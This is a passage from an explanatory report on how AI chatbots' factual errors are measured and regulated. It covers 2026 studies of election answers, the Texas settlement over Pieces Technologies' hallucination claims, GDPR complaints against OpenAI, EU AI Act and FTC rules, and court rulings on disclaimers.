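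McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of her story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface. This objection is reasonable in principle, because a product can have instructions and tools that the underlying model lacks. The nonprofit replied that it had compared those answers with Claude's answers on the web and found them similar, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot judge how well it answers the objection. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

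In the announcement, Gardner does not give the size of the October sample or say who graded the answers, but promises a full methodology in the final report. The products also refused, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of Spanish questions about voting, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Other tests in 2026 produced very different headline figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on many subjects. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on another study for TIME.

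| Report | What counted against an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government, election questions | A failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Bloomberg Government, election questions | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Nix, voting questions | Incomplete or outdated | nearly a third |
| Gardner, voting questions | Wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Gardner, voting questions | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
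| Gardner, all questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |

The tests used different questions and products, so nobody can say how much of the spread comes from the definitions alone. But within each study, the rate fell steeply as the definition narrowed. An incomplete answer may matter as much to a voter as a false one, for example if it leaves out a required form of identification. The two failures are still different, because a product could eliminate every false statement and still give incomplete answers.

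The accuracy of answers about elections may depend less on the model than on its sources. OpenAI said in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that, starting in the fall, ChatGPT would display voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works and vote counts from the Associated Press. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI, found that their answers were becoming more accurate but were still incomplete and inconsistent.

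### One severe hallucination in 100,000

Texas, unlike the people who ran these tests, can make a company change its advertising. In September 2024 it reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces advertised fewer than one "severe" hallucination per 100,000 and a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001%. These two limits are equal, so a hospital would need the company's definitions of "severe" and "critical" to know how the measures differed.

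Such a low rate is also very hard to verify. If it refers to whole summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 contains one. If it refers to individual claims instead, and a summary contains 20 of them, up to one summary in 5,000 could have a severe error. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. For 5.4 million summaries, the first reading allows for about 54 severe errors and the second for about 1,080.

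The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the advertised figures "likely inaccurate" but did not offer a measured rate. He argued that the claims may have violated the Texas law on deceptive trade practices because they were "false, misleading, or deceptive" (Troutman, 2024). The case is weaker evidence about the product than the Stanford study is about legal tools, because Texas published neither test cases nor a definition of error.

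The Texas settlement with Pieces mainly affected disclosure. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* says that Pieces must clearly define any accuracy metric it uses in its advertising and explain how it calculated the metric. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* says the company can instead have a third-party auditor substantiate the claim. The settlement does not require Pieces to reach a particular level of accuracy, or to publish an error rate if it makes no claim about one.

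Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate" and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas may end it after one, and Pieces paid no money to settle. No court decided whether the advertised rate was accurate.

### Legal duties to be accurate

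The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are not. The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this rule in two complaints against OpenAI. It filed one in April 2024 for a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could only block certain information from appearing. In this complaint, noyb is asking a regulator to treat as unlawful the kind of error that the statistical theory predicts for base models, though a developer could comply by making the finished model decline to answer.

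The second complaint was filed in Norway in March 2025, after Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself and it falsely told him that he had murdered two of his children. The answer also included correct details, such as the name of his home town. Neither complaint is a ruling, so they show how the accuracy rule might apply to a language model but do not settle what the rule requires.

The rule covers only information about identifiable people, so a wrong birthday may break it but a wrong voting deadline does not. It gives individuals a way to have errors about themselves corrected, but it does not require a company to tell the public how often its product makes errors.

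The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an error rate. It requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to state their accuracy level, and the metric behind it, in the instructions for use. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and helping judges research the law. The entry for judges does not cover research tools for law firms, like those in the Stanford study, even if they run on the same model as a tool for judges. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as elevators.

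Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have different duties under the Act, most of which began in August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale threats to public safety. These duties do not require developers to publish how often their models state falsehoods in ordinary use. If a company builds a hiring system on such a model, the accuracy duty applies to the provider of that system.

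US law applies mainly to the claims a company chooses to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and it expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they advertise it. In 2025, it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, the kind of competing measurement that was missing in Texas. In 2026, according to The New Republic, the FTC proposed a policy under which secretly steering a chatbot toward ideological goals might count as consumer fraud. The proposal would not set a standard for ordinary mistakes.

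Under rules like these, a relative claim such as OpenAI's "30% less common" is probably safe if the company ran the test and describes it fairly, even if readers never learn how many errors remain. When a company publishes no error rate, as in Google's model cards, regulators have even less to challenge. Deception law can apply to an omission that makes a statement misleading, but it creates no general duty to report errors. The law may discourage disclosure, because a developer takes on legal risk with every figure it publishes and very little with a vague warning.

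### Whether a warning is enough

Chat assistants typically carry a notice that they can make mistakes. In May 2025, a state court in Georgia gave such warnings considerable weight in a defamation case. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that the output might be wrong, and a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. The court also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any harm, and the journalist had quickly discovered that the story was false. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it leaves open how a court would rule if a reader believed the falsehood and acted on it.

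In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule, and the airline argued that he could have checked it. The tribunal reasoned that a customer has no way to know that one part of a company's website is less reliable than another. This was a small claim against the company that used the chatbot, not the developer of a model, and the error concerned the airline's own policy. Developers of general assistants have a better case for telling users to check answers, because their products answer questions on a much wider range of subjects.

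Each dispute concerned a single false answer. A disclaimer protects a company less when it has advertised an accuracy rate, because the FTC has long held that fine print contradicting a headline claim does not stop that claim from being deceptive. A notice that a product can make mistakes would therefore do little to protect a company that advertises the product as free of hallucinations.

In a preliminary report in May 2024, a joint task force of European data protection authorities wrote that telling users that ChatGPT's output is unreliable helps prevent misunderstandings but does not by itself satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule.
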